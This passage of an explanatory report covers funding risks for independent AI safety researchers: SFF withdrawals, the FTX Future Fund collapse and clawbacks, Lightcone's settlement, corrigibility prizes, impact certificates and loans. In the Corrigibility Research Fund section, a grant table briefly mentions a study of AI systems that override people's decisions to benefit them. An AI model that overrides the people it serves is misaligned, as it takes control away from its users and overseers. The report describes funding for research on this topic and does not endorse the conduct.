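One reason to let a funder withdraw is that it has not yet promised the money. Donors are entitled to choose what they support, and they may learn something important after the recommenders finish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund writes that SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange. That responsibility would mean little if SFC and the funders had to go ahead with grants they had come to think harmful.

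General support makes it especially hard to separate the work from the person, because a funder that gives a researcher money to pursue their own ideas relies on that person's judgement and helps to raise their standing. A funder that pays for a specific proof can simply judge the proof. If funders couldn't reconsider after an announcement, they would probably investigate applicants' public lives more thoroughly beforehand or announce later. Either would lengthen a process that applicants already find slow.

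But a researcher may act on an announcement before any money arrives. They might turn down a job or stop applying elsewhere, and the funder doesn't share those losses. A public withdrawal can also damage the researcher's reputation with other funders, who may hear about the objection without studying the remarks behind it. The fund could answer that it had already announced the recommendation, and that deleting the name without explanation would also have caused speculation.

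A broad standard could affect researchers whom the fund never considers dropping. The phrase "contrary to the values of SFF" gives them little idea of which statements would lose them a grant. Those who depend on a few donors may avoid controversial subjects, including criticism of the donors or their allies. They would then lose some of the freedom to speak that the Long-Term Future Fund valued in independent researchers.

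SFF already has a way to publish disagreement without cancelling a grant. It marks a recommendation with one asterisk when a recommender publicly opposes it, and with two when more than one does. In 2025 the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks and kept its $667,000 recommendation. But this system only covers recommenders' objections to a grant the funder still wants to make, so it doesn't help when the funders themselves no longer want to pay.

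Much depends on whether the funder objects to conduct that affects the work, such as faking results or misusing money, or to unrelated opinions. Few people would expect a funder to pay someone it had caught faking results. If the objection is to opinions, a researcher can fairly ask to know the rule in advance. SFC's refusal to work with people who advocate violence is such a rule, though people could still disagree about what counts as advocacy.

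Funders could reduce the harm without giving up their freedom to withdraw. They could sign agreements before publishing names, hear from the researcher before announcing a withdrawal, and pay the researcher for a few months while he or she looks for other income. For someone paid $100,000 a year, three months would cost $25,000. Some funders would resist paying someone whose statements they found seriously objectionable, but they could limit the payment to cases that don't involve dishonesty or threats.

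### Shorter waits at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, is meant to offer nearly everything the S-process does with less work for applicants and evaluators. According to Manifund, the original plan was to hold a round every three months, and the goal is now one every month. Habryka hoped to reach that pace in early 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. People can apply at any time, and the platform also imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some applicants don't have to fill in another form.

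Funders pay 5% on top of each grant, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators, so a $100,000 grant costs them $105,000. The rates are lower for very large amounts. Paying evaluators may help with the kind of time shortage that the Long-Term Future Fund had.

Lightcone Commons also gives some people, called direct grantors, budgets for grants they can make immediately and on their own authority. If the next round funds the same project, the first money it allocates goes to repaying the grantor's budget. For example, if a direct grantor gives a researcher $20,000 and the round later allocates $50,000, the grantor's budget gets $20,000 back and the researcher receives another $30,000. If the round allocates only $5,000, the grantor presumably recovers that amount and has $15,000 less to give to others. This rewards direct grantors for finding projects that the evaluators will later support,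 but discourages them from backing researchers whom only they believe in.

The first round was slower than the monthly target. It closed to applications on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By 1 November the platform had not published a list of grants, which it expected to total about $45 million. Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events, said that day that the funders had "decided to collectively grant" it $275,000. Recipients had evidently begun to hear the results before the public did, which gives funders and recipients time to settle problems privately.

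Faster decisions would shorten the time a researcher has to live on savings while waiting, but a funder could still change its mind before paying. SFF and Lightcone Commons also share their main donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz both contributed to the first Lightcone Commons round, so a researcher who lost the two donors' support at SFF would have to rely more on the platform's smaller funders or on a direct grantor willing to pay immediately.

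## Promised grants from a bankrupt funder: the FTX Future Fund

A funder may also be unable to pay a grant it wants to pay. The FTX Future Fund promised money to many people in 2022, then collapsed along with FTX. Grantees lost payments they were counting on, and some faced demands to return money they had already spent.

### Nine months of grants

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied most of the money for the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion.

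The fund's launch announcement invited people with suitable projects to apply by 21 March. The fund also invited 21 part-time regrantors to choose grants themselves. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) gives their typical budgets as $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend in about six months. A year later, the smallest budget Manifund offered its first regrantors was a fifth of the low end of that range. In June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) wrote that its main aim for the year was to test new ways of giving money, and that it had tested open applications and regranting the most.

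The fund made about $100 million in grants. Some of the largest went to organisations with ties to its staff. Fortune (2022) reported grants of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, whose website listed two members of the fund's team, Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, as advisers.

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The fund's team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him a year later.

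### Grantees without their money

According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), some of the fund's grantees had never received money they were promised, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to.

The collapse put several academic projects at risk, including philosophical work on AI, according to Philosophy News' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants*. A professor who lost such a grant would usually still have a salary, but an independent researcher could lose their income along with the project. Within days of the bankruptcy, the managing counsel of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that some recipients needed to know whether they could pay their rent.

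Much less is public about individuals than about organisations, especially about anyone who left a job or moved house because of a promised grant. They had a good reason to keep quiet, because grantees were urged in legal updates to assume that FTX's lawyers would read whatever they posted.

Suppose a researcher quit a job in September 2022 because the fund had promised them $100,000, half on 1 October and half in January. The January payment would never have arrived. If the researcher had a binding agreement, they might have been able to claim the missing $50,000 as an unsecured creditor (someone owed money with no property pledged as security). But the counsel warned that there might be nothing left for such creditors, particularly those who had never deposited money with FTX. The researcher would also have had to worry about whether they could keep the first $50,000.

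### How an estate can demand a gift back

When a company files for bankruptcy, the court protects its remaining property for the people it owes. This property, along with the company's legal claims against others, is called the bankruptcy estate. FTX's filing covered 134 companies in its group. A clawback then works roughly like this:

1. The estate's lawyers search past payments for ones that unfairly left less for creditors.
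2. They write to the recipients and ask for the money.
3. Each recipient can pay, negotiate or refuse.
4. If they don't agree, the estate can sue, and a judge decides whether the recipient must pay.

Gifts are vulnerable to clawback in bankruptcy because a company that gives away $1 million has $1 million less for its creditors, however well the recipient uses the money. If donations could never be clawed back, the owners of a failing company could give its remaining money to causes they liked and leave their customers with nothing.

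US law gives the estate two main kinds of claim. A preference claim can recover payments from the 90 days before the filing, and is mainly meant to stop a company from paying some creditors ahead of others. A fraudulent transfer claim can recover payments from the two years before the filing if the company made them to keep money from creditors, or if it was insolvent and received too little in return. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so all of its grants fell within the two years.

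The counsel thought the estate would probably ask for the return of money paid out since about 11 August. One reader had spoken to lawyers who considered preference claims "very unlikely" to apply to the fund's grantees. Another reader pointed out that both could be right, since a demand letter costs little to send even when the claim is weak.

The estate can bring a fraudulent transfer claim against a recipient who knew nothing about the fraud. An honest recipient can generally keep the money only to the extent that they gave the company something of value for it. A supplier could point to the computers it sold FTX, and a researcher could point to a paper, but one of the counsel's readers argued that charitable work would not restore any financial value to FTX.

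A 1998 law gives charities some protection when a donor goes bankrupt. In a discussion of the claim against Lightcone, Habryka regretted that the law covers donations from people but not companies. A reader replied that extending it to companies wouldn't have helped much, since it doesn't apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors.

Having spent the money doesn't protect a recipient either, because the estate's claim is for the full amount paid. If the researcher in the example had spent $15,000 on rent and computing before the estate demanded repayment, they could return $35,000 at once but would have to find the rest from savings or later income. Someone who had spent the whole $50,000 would have none of the grant left to return or to pay a lawyer.

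The FTX estate had less practical reason to pursue small grantees than large ones. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and its lawyers sought money from the largest recipients first, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. According to a reader's analysis in *Habryka's Quick takes*, the estate told the court in the settlement papers that suing the many smaller recipients to whom Effective Ventures had passed FTX's money would have cost too much to be worthwhile.

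The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue grantees. It appears not to have extended this deadline, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Grantees should therefore have been safe since November 2024, unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to pause the deadline. A demand letter alone didn't pause it. Still, keeping $50,000 unspent for two years would have been hard for someone living on small grants.

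Cases that began before the deadline could continue, but not all of them succeeded. In July 2025 FTX agreed to drop suits against six political organisations over about $28.75 million in donations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). In January 2026 the trust recovering money for FTX's creditors was still fighting a former employee's effort to have $650,000 of bonus pay he was owed go to a non-profit (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay*).

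### What Lightcone paid

Lightcone's case shows in unusual detail what a clawback costs, although Lightcone is an organisation with staff and lawyers, not an independent researcher. It received about $4 million from FTX in 2022, mostly for shared offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI researchers, and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Lightcone was then a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that acted as its fiscal sponsor.

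In mid-2023 Lightcone was trying to raise $3 million to $6 million for the following year. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, Habryka told donors that between nothing and $4 million might go towards clawbacks. He thought Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million, though he wasn't confident in the number and found the legal position very unclear. If clawbacks had reached $4 million, two-thirds of even a $6 million campaign would have gone to FTX's creditors.

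A reader warned that publishing these figures might encourage someone to sue. Habryka had considered this risk and consulted CFAR before deciding to publish. The figures showed donors that some of their money might go toward settling past claims instead of new work. But the estate's lawyers could read them too, and an admission that Lightcone owed $1.5 million would have made it awkward to offer less in a settlement.

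Habryka says Lightcone offered a smaller sum, about $700,000, apparently out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records that the estate sued in Delaware on 13 May 2024. The defendants were CFAR, the FTX Foundation and two Lightcone companies, one of which had never done anything except receive a $50 deposit from Habryka.

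The estate complained that CFAR had ignored its messages for months. Habryka admitted he hadn't answered some of them. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait before replying. He later thought following this advice was a mistake.

The two sides also disagreed about the amount. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* lists a $2 million grant in March 2022 and another 14 transfers, totalling $2.9 million, by October. It counts a $1 million deposit for Lightcone's property separately. According to Habryka, that deposit was part of the roughly $5 million demand, and Lightcone had never owned it. The company holding the deposit during the sale was due to return it to FTX around the time of the bankruptcy but couldn't reach anyone there.

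In July 2024 CFAR asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says* reports its main argument, that the donations had never belonged to the bankrupt estate. This argument matters to any grantee paid through a foundation, which may not itself be bankrupt, but the dispute ended in a settlement.

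In its appeal for 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed that it had settled for $1.7 million, which it described as about half of what FTX had given it. Legal fees came to another 15% of the grants. If the grants totalled $4 million, the fees were about $600,000 and the total cost was $2.3 million, more than three times the offer the estate had refused. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence, and a lone researcher would have had to do that work instead of research.

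Lightcone could pay only because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, and the company that runs the fund provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. Tallinn planned to pay only half of each later grant the fund recommended for Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million, so the fund would have to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone received full payments again. Few independent researchers have a donor who expects to give them enough to make such an advance possible.

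### Emergency funding

Open Philanthropy took emergency applications from grantees who had lost FTX money, including those working on AI safety. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it judged these applications by its usual standard of cost-effectiveness. A researcher chosen by one of FTX's regrantors could therefore still end up with nothing if their work didn't meet that standard.

Open Philanthropy's counsel also explained the law and worked on finding legal help, but could not advise individual grantees because Open Philanthropy was the counsel's only client. Other funding was becoming harder to get, as the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants that November.

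Funders were also less willing to help with old debts than with new work. In 2023, Habryka asked both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made a grant without saying what it was for, but the amount barely covered Lightcone's existing bills. Their reluctance is understandable, since a donation for this purpose would have produced no research, but it left grantees who had already spent their FTX money and wanted to repay it with few ways to do so.

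Individual donors covered part of the shortfall. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Lightcone's annual spending still fell from about $8 million to about $3 million.

### Should grantees return money that no court demands?

Once it was clear that FTX had taken its customers' money, some grantees felt they should return their grants whether or not the law required it. One of Habryka's readers asked why Lightcone hadn't returned the money voluntarily, given how often he had criticised the harm connected with FTX. Habryka answered that he probably would have if Lightcone had been able to, but it ran out of money in early 2023.

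Another reader argued more generally for the customers, saying that a charity that had spent an FTX donation had at least achieved something with it, while the customers whose money it was had received nothing. On this view, good research doesn't reduce what a grantee owes, because the customers never agreed to pay for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the day after the bankruptcy that people shouldn't injure themselves by returning money for work they had already done. They had kept their side of the agreement, and many had turned down other income to do so. A researcher who had lived on a grant for six months would have had to borrow or use savings to repay it, and would have become another victim of the fraud. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* favoured helping the estate recover money. After a reader objected, its author added a warning in capital letters that the advice was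 probably very bad legally.

Both arguments have force, but the case for returning money is stronger for unspent grants than for money already spent. A grantee who still had $40,000 in November 2022 could return it without undoing any past agreement, and spending it after the news would have meant knowingly spending what was probably customers' money. The case for going into debt to return wages for months of honest work is much weaker. Habryka's figure of $1.5 million, well under half of what Lightcone had received, was also a middle position.

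In December 2022 FTX announced a process for grantees to return money voluntarily. Open Philanthropy's *Process for Returning FTX Funds Announced* warned them to get a release of claims, a signed promise that the estate would not pursue them further. A grantee who returned $20,000 of a $50,000 grant without a release might still be sued for the rest. Giving the money directly to a customer who had lost savings could be worse, because the estate could still demand the full $50,000.

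### Reducing the risk

It is worth waiting for grant money to arrive before giving up a job or signing a lease, even though the bankruptcy estate can still claw it back. Lightcone kept some of what FTX had paid it, while a grantee still waiting for a first payment in November 2022 had at best a claim against a failed funder.

Savings help with a missed payment and, for a while, with a clawback. Before tax, a researcher who receives $60,000 at once and spends $3,000 a month would still have $51,000 after 90 days, enough to return most of the grant. After 15 months they would have only $15,000, although a fraudulent transfer claim could still cover the whole payment. Researchers can keep several months' expenses in reserve and stop spending a grant as soon as there is serious evidence that its funder is insolvent or fraudulent, but they can't sensibly leave every grant unspent for two years.

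Having several funders helps only if they don't all withdraw or cut their support at once. Lightcone had three large funders in 2022. FTX went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy's main donor stopped supporting Lightcone for other reasons, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund halved its payments to recover the settlement money. Habryka's very rough estimate is that this left Lightcone with a sixth of its earlier funding. A researcher with two grants should find out whether the same donor funds both, and whether that donor's wealth depends on a single company.

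## Payment after the work: corrigibility prizes and impact certificates

Grantees of the FTX Future Fund lost money that the fund had promised them. A researcher who hopes for a prize doesn't face this risk, because no one has promised them money, but they have to cover their own expenses until a judge decides.

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which opened in 2026, pays for research before and after it is done. By the end of September it had awarded $132,000 in advance grants to eight of more than 100 applicants, and $75,000 in prizes for existing research. The two methods are easier to compare because one person judged both the grants and the prizes, and all were for work on the same subject.

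### Who judges, and what won

A corrigible AI system would help the people in charge of it to find its flaws, correct it and shut it down. Max Harms (2026), in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, argues that corrigibility is a simpler goal to train into a system than the whole of human morality, and that very few people study it directly. Harms works at MIRI and manages the fund alone as an unpaid volunteer. Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to this kind of research, provided the money to start it. Lightcone houses the fund and has the final say on every payment. Harms doesn't make awards to himself, his family or anyone at MIRI.

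Applicants for advance grants asked for about $2.5 million in total, and the fund paid about 5% of that. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, describes the eight grants:

| Recipient | Planned work | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | A test of how corrigibly models behave, and an attempt to train a corrigible one | $35,000 |
| Jared Glover | A study of how language models represent corrigibility internally | $20,000 |
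| Florian Dietz | A separate channel for a model to flag its own misbehaviour | $20,000 |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | A mathematical definition of corrigibility | $20,000 |
| Rubi Hudson's research group | Ways to reveal what drives an AI system's decisions | $20,000 |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | Games that demonstrate corrigibility | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek | A low-budget attempt to train a corrigible model | $3,000 |
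| Nick R., a physician | A pilot study of AI systems that override people's decisions to benefit them | $1,500 |

Many of these people were new to the field, and Harms accepted that there was a good chance they wouldn't produce much of importance. He wanted to bring in outsiders and hoped some would stay.

The prizes went to more people in smaller amounts. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, counts about two dozen winners in roughly a dozen teams, so the average was about $3,100 per winner. Hudson received $14,000 for a paper on giving AI systems goals that accept updates, which Harms considered perhaps the clearest advance of the past year. Harms passed over Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, John Wentworth and other well-known contributors because he preferred to spend a small budget on people who weren't yet established.

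Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in further prizes in December. The deadline for a second round of advance grants was 31 October, and Manifund found no results from that round the next day.

### Is finished work easier to judge?

The argument for prizes starts from how hard it is to predict research. If a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan for one, a funder who waits for the paper will waste less money on failures. Researchers can also skip the application and spend that time on their work. And if prizes are large and regular enough, people will start good projects in the hope of winning one.

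Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace, who studies how AI may develop, made much of this case a decade earlier in *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015). They preferred to pay for completed work because evaluating it also produces useful information about what succeeds, and they hoped to reward people for performing well rather than for being good at raising money.

Harms's experience with grants supports the claim that proposals are hard to judge. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (Harms, 2026), he writes that he expected many applicants to lie, and that about 75% of the proposals seemed unpromising. As a check, he gave 93 of them to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, along with a draft of his own method. He and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in 21% of cases. After looking again, Harms switched to Claude's opinion on about 13% of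 the applications.

He also gave weight to who the applicants were, because a record of good work is harder to fake than a proposal. He admitted that this favours people who are already known. Judging a finished paper reduces this problem, because funders don't have to guess whether an unknown researcher will write it.

People can still disagree about what a finished paper is worth. Harms admired Hudson's paper but argued with him publicly about its approach to corrigibility. Harms described his prizes as more ad hoc than he would like and told readers not to take the exact amounts too seriously. Another judge could have chosen different winners without making any obvious mistake.

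Reading plans in advance also lets a funder improve them. Several grantees first sent Harms proposals that he more or less rejected, then returned with much better ones. Wang and Liu's submission was marginal until he pushed them to think harder about the concept itself. If he had given the same advice six months later, it would have been too late to save them any work.

Researchers don't have to apply for prizes, but somebody has to notice their work. Harms watches LessWrong and other sites where researchers publish, and asks readers to send him suggestions. He still missed Hudson's excellent paper when it came out in 2025, which he found embarrassing. He read every grant application, so he would have noticed Hudson sooner if Hudson had applied for a grant. An unknown researcher should probably send the judge a short pitch.

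### How soon the value shows

Prizes work best when a judge can soon tell good research from bad. A mathematician can check a proof within weeks, and a programmer can run software the day it appears. Judging whether an idea will help control AI systems that don't exist yet may take many years, and the researcher needs money in the meantime.

If Joseph Bloom had depended on prizes instead of Manifund's regrants, his early grid-world research would probably have earned him very little, and he might have had to take another job before he reached the more valuable project.

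Harms tries to allow for slow recognition by letting the same work win more than once, including in later years. This helps a researcher whose paper turns out to be better than it first seemed, but only if the fund still exists, and Harms warns that its long-term future is not guaranteed.

A delay also weakens the incentive. Hudson published before the fund opened, so the $14,000 can't have persuaded him to write that paper. It could encourage him or others to write more if they expect further prizes. Harms wants the awards to become "regular, predictable, and large" for this reason, but two rounds in one year don't yet give researchers much basis for planning.

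### Six months without pay

Suppose a researcher needs $30,000 to live for six months and has a one-in-four chance of winning a $60,000 prize at the end. On average, the funder pays $15,000 for work that costs $30,000, and researchers cover the difference. This is one way that prizes can buy more research per dollar than grants, which Harms says they sometimes do.

The same prize looks very different depending on how much money the researcher has at the start:

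| Starting position | If they lose (three in four) | If they win (one in four) |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 in savings | $10,000 left | $70,000 |
| $10,000 in savings | Money runs out after two months | Can't finish without other income |
| $10,000 in savings and a $20,000 grant | Nothing left | $60,000 |

The researcher with $40,000 can afford one attempt but loses money on average. Four attempts would cost $120,000, and the chance of losing all four is 32%. The researcher with $10,000 must either take a job, which leaves less time for the project, or borrow against the prize and repay the loan even if somebody else wins.

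A grant of $20,000 makes the gamble reasonable, because the researcher then risks $10,000 for a prize worth $15,000 on average. Harms hopes for this combination, with grants getting projects started and prizes supporting the best of them more fully. Someone like Dietz, an independent researcher who Harms says depends on grants like his, could hardly take part without one.

Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Restrictions*, also recognised that somebody has to provide the initial money, and suggested that researchers or small donors could pay for a modest project and expand it as it succeeded. This suits a website or an experiment better than a person's time, because a researcher's rent stays the same even if the project is small.

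Real contests have offered worse odds than one in four. AI Alignment Awards, which ran contests on corrigibility and a related problem, advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. According to its list of winners, it received 118 submissions, of which seven won between $5,000 and $16,000 and five won $1,000, so about one in ten earned anything. *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano, reports that an earlier contest drew more than 40 entries and divided $15,000 among six winners.

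Prizes of this size mostly suit people who already have an income. One reader looked at 16 awards from several rounds of the earlier contest and thought that none had gone to anyone with a full-time commitment outside AI safety. A winner corrected this, saying he had written his entry in his spare time while studying and doing research on molecular design. It is easier to fit an essay around another occupation than six months of experiments.

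### Selling shares in a project

Impact certificates are meant to let someone else carry the researcher's living costs until a prize arrives. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* compares them to venture capital, in which investors buy part of a young company and profit if it succeeds. For a research project, it would work like this:

1. The researcher issues a certificate for the credit from a planned project and offers shares in it.
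2. Investors who expect the project to succeed buy shares, and the researcher lives on the money while doing the work.
3. A later funder examines the result and, if it is good, buys the shares.
4. The investors divide the payment in proportion to their holdings. If nobody buys, they lose their money and the researcher owes them nothing.

The researcher can also keep some shares and receive part of any later payment. This gives them a reason to do good work after the investors have paid.

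Certificates can't make up for a prize that is too small. In the example, the entire certificate is worth $15,000 on average, so an investor looking for a profit won't pay $30,000 for it. The prize would have to be $120,000 for the investor to break even, or $240,000 if the researcher kept half the shares. An investor with many projects can survive a run of failures that would ruin one researcher, but still needs the successes to cover the losses.

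Harms has invited researchers and investors to try such partnerships with his fund, but his current prizes give investors little reason to accept. A $14,000 award wouldn't repay an investor who had covered six months at $5,000 a month, even if winning had been certain. The investor would also depend on one judge's opinion and risk the fund closing. And the researcher would have to pitch to an investor before starting, which prizes were supposed to make unnecessary.

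### What the trials found

Christiano and Grace tested the last step on its own in 2015 by buying certificates for work that people had already done. *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* describes a plan to spend $10,000 over the year in ten rounds of $1,000. According to *2015 impact purchase*, sellers named the lowest payment they would accept, and an auction combined these prices with the buyers' estimates of each project's value. The auction was meant to give sellers no reason to exaggerate their price.

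Eight people or groups submitted work to the first round, including research, translation, mentoring and party planning. The buyers had $1,000 to spend, an average of $125 per submission. In *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), they stressed that they had needed to judge very quickly to keep the effort in proportion to the money.

One seller, Ben Kuhn, had reviewed the research on donation matching. In *Explaining impact purchases*, he reported selling half the credit for the review and told readers to consider it only half as much of a good deed on his part. The buyers put the implied price of the whole review at about $1,200, so the half he sold would have brought him roughly $600. He had already done the work, without support from any investor.

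Christiano and Grace spent $5,000 over the first five rounds. *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015) described what they had learned about judging accurately, avoiding bias, handling joint projects and attracting sellers. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) announced a single, simpler round for the other $5,000, in which sellers needed to send only one sentence, a price and an optional link.

Manifund's first trial, in 2023, added investors. The blogger Scott Alexander and the prediction site Manifold Markets promised at least $20,000 for successful projects related to forecasting. Alexander's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* describes how investors funded 18 projects, which five judges assessed about six months later. Some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others ended up worth far more than investors had predicted. The system therefore moved the risk of failure from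 the people doing the work to the investors. But the guaranteed $20,000 came to about $1,100 per project, too little to support anyone for long.

A larger round followed in 2024. According to Manifund's review of the round, Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and offered the other applicants a place in an impact market. Manifund lists 86 projects in that market. It excluded the judges' favourites, which they had already chosen for ordinary grants. Investors in this round also couldn't keep their profits, because Manifund required all the money to remain charitable. They could use the profits to support more projects, which might attract generous donors but not people who wanted a return.

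Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, reviewed these efforts in *What happened to impact markets*. He concluded that the plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". Few people have both the skill and the time to pick early projects, and organising the investors, judges and payments takes too much work when the sums are small. Manifund also had little to do during the six months before the first projects were ready to judge, so it turned to regranting. At a 2026 conference where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers, Chen offered a session on the future of impact markets and nobody signed up.

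Chen still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate charitable money on a large scale. For now, he suggests that founders start ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares early, and a large funder could later pay the company for good work, under laws that investors already understand. This might suit a team building a safety tool. A lone theorist would have to set up a company to sell shares in a paper. Harms couldn't provide an advance grant for this, because his fund can't pay for someone to start a for-profit business.

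### Profits from dangerous work

An investor in a certificate can lose only what they paid for it, even if the project does far more damage than that. Suppose a $30,000 project has a 50% chance of producing something a later funder would buy for $100,000, and a 50% chance of doing $300,000 worth of harm by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. The investor receives $50,000 on average, a profit of $20,000. The project is bad for everyone else, because on average it does $100,000 of net harm, even before counting its cost.

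A careful grantmaker would consider both outcomes before paying, but a judge who sees only finished work will mostly hear about the projects that went well. A researcher who works for a prize without investors faces the same problem, though a market could give many more people a reason to back such projects.

The later funder could pay only what the project was worth as a gamble when it began, rather than rewarding lucky results. In the example, it would pay nothing, and investors who expected this would stay away. But the judge would then have to estimate how likely each outcome had seemed at the start, which is the kind of prediction that paying afterwards was supposed to avoid.

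Investors could instead put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. This would discourage reckless bets, but few investors could cover the damage from a serious AI accident, and the harm might appear years after they got the deposit back. Researchers who fund their own work might not be able to afford a deposit.

Funders can also rule out certain work in advance. Harms won't pay for research that he expects to speed up AI progress notably, although investors could still hope that a less cautious funder would buy it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a $5–20 million prize for security inspections between leading AI companies. It lets candidates ask beforehand whether their plans would qualify, and will consider grants to help fund the inspections. The prize is aimed at organisations, but a researcher could benefit from the same arrangement, because checking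 plans first can stop a harmful project before much time or money goes into it.

Such checks depend on agreement about what is harmful. In the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, a reader argued that public research on corrigibility does more harm than good, because very powerful, obedient AI would strengthen whoever controlled it. Harms agreed the danger was serious, but thought people could limit it, for example by requiring several people to approve an order and giving others time to block it. He had already set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility, and said he might reward a strong argument that the research he funds is a mistake.

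## Borrowing to do research: loans and recoverable grants

Researchers who work for prizes have to cover their own living costs, and some borrow the money. Whether the lender is repaid depends on the borrower's later income rather than on the research.

### A proposal that funders should lend

In *There should be Effective altruism loaning, not just funding*, a medical student in Taiwan urged Coefficient Giving and other large funders to offer loans as well as grants, arguing that loans would eventually increase a funder's money while grants use it up. The student put a doctor's salary at $170,000 a year in Taiwan and $400,000 in the United States, and the extra cost of an American medical school at $400,000. A loan could pay that extra cost, or pay for opening a private clinic in Taiwan. Either way, the student expected to repay the loan and then donate $250,000 to $500,000 more over a lifetime.

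The post didn't suggest an interest rate, though the result depends heavily on the rate. If a funder lent $400,000 without interest and every borrower repaid in full after ten years, the funder would still have given up about $250,000 that it could have earned at 5% a year, enough to cancel out the lower estimate of the extra donations.

One reader pointed out that scholarships and student lenders already exist, so a charitable loan might only replace money the student could have found elsewhere. A funder would also have to investigate each borrower, which could cost a lot compared with the size of the loan. A borrower could promise to donate $1 million just to get the loan, and although a court might enforce the repayments, it probably wouldn't enforce the donations. Another reader thought funders would make more money for charity by investing in AI.

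The student had partly answered the first objection by saying that international students can't borrow in the US. This is an exaggeration, since some private lenders accept them, often with a co-signer, but lenders do turn many away. Adam Gleave raised a related problem in the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021). He was often reluctant to pay for doctorates because most good candidates find money elsewhere, which leaves a fund with many applicants whom other funders have rejected. He made an exception for a student whose nationality and late application ruled out most of the usual sources. A charitable lender could similarly look for people whom banks refuse for reasons unrelated to their ability to repay.

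The proposal works less well for research. On the student's figures, the higher American salary would cover the extra tuition in less than two years, before tax. Research mostly benefits other people and may not raise the researcher's income. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would let a poorly paid doctoral student do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week. A donor might reasonably pay for those hours, but a student who borrowed the $20,000 would have to repay it without having earned anything from the extra work.

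### What is public about personal loans

Few loans to AI safety or existential-risk researchers are public. According to *Ideas for Improving Funding for Individual EAs*, most small-scale funding happens informally between people who know each other. Friends have little reason to publish the terms of a loan, especially if the borrower has fallen behind on repayments.

In 2010, a researcher asked for funding in a LessWrong post titled *Lets make a deal*. He was writing a paper on how an AI system could work out what humanity would want if it knew more, and was also studying string theory. He needed at least AUD$1,000 a month and was already living on small private loans and casual work. He invited gifts, loans or payments for services, and noted that a payment turns out to be a loan if it is refunded because the work wasn't done.

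He didn't propose an amount, an interest rate or a repayment date. When a reader asked what he wanted money for, he replied that this was negotiable. Most of the discussion was about whether string theory had anything to do with AI, and whether the field's leading institute should have funded him if his approach was any good. A donor could sensibly ask these questions, but a lender would also have needed to know how he expected to earn the money to repay. He hoped for a university position but hadn't found one. One reader offered to pay him for help with algebraic geometry homework, but nobody in the thread offered a loan.

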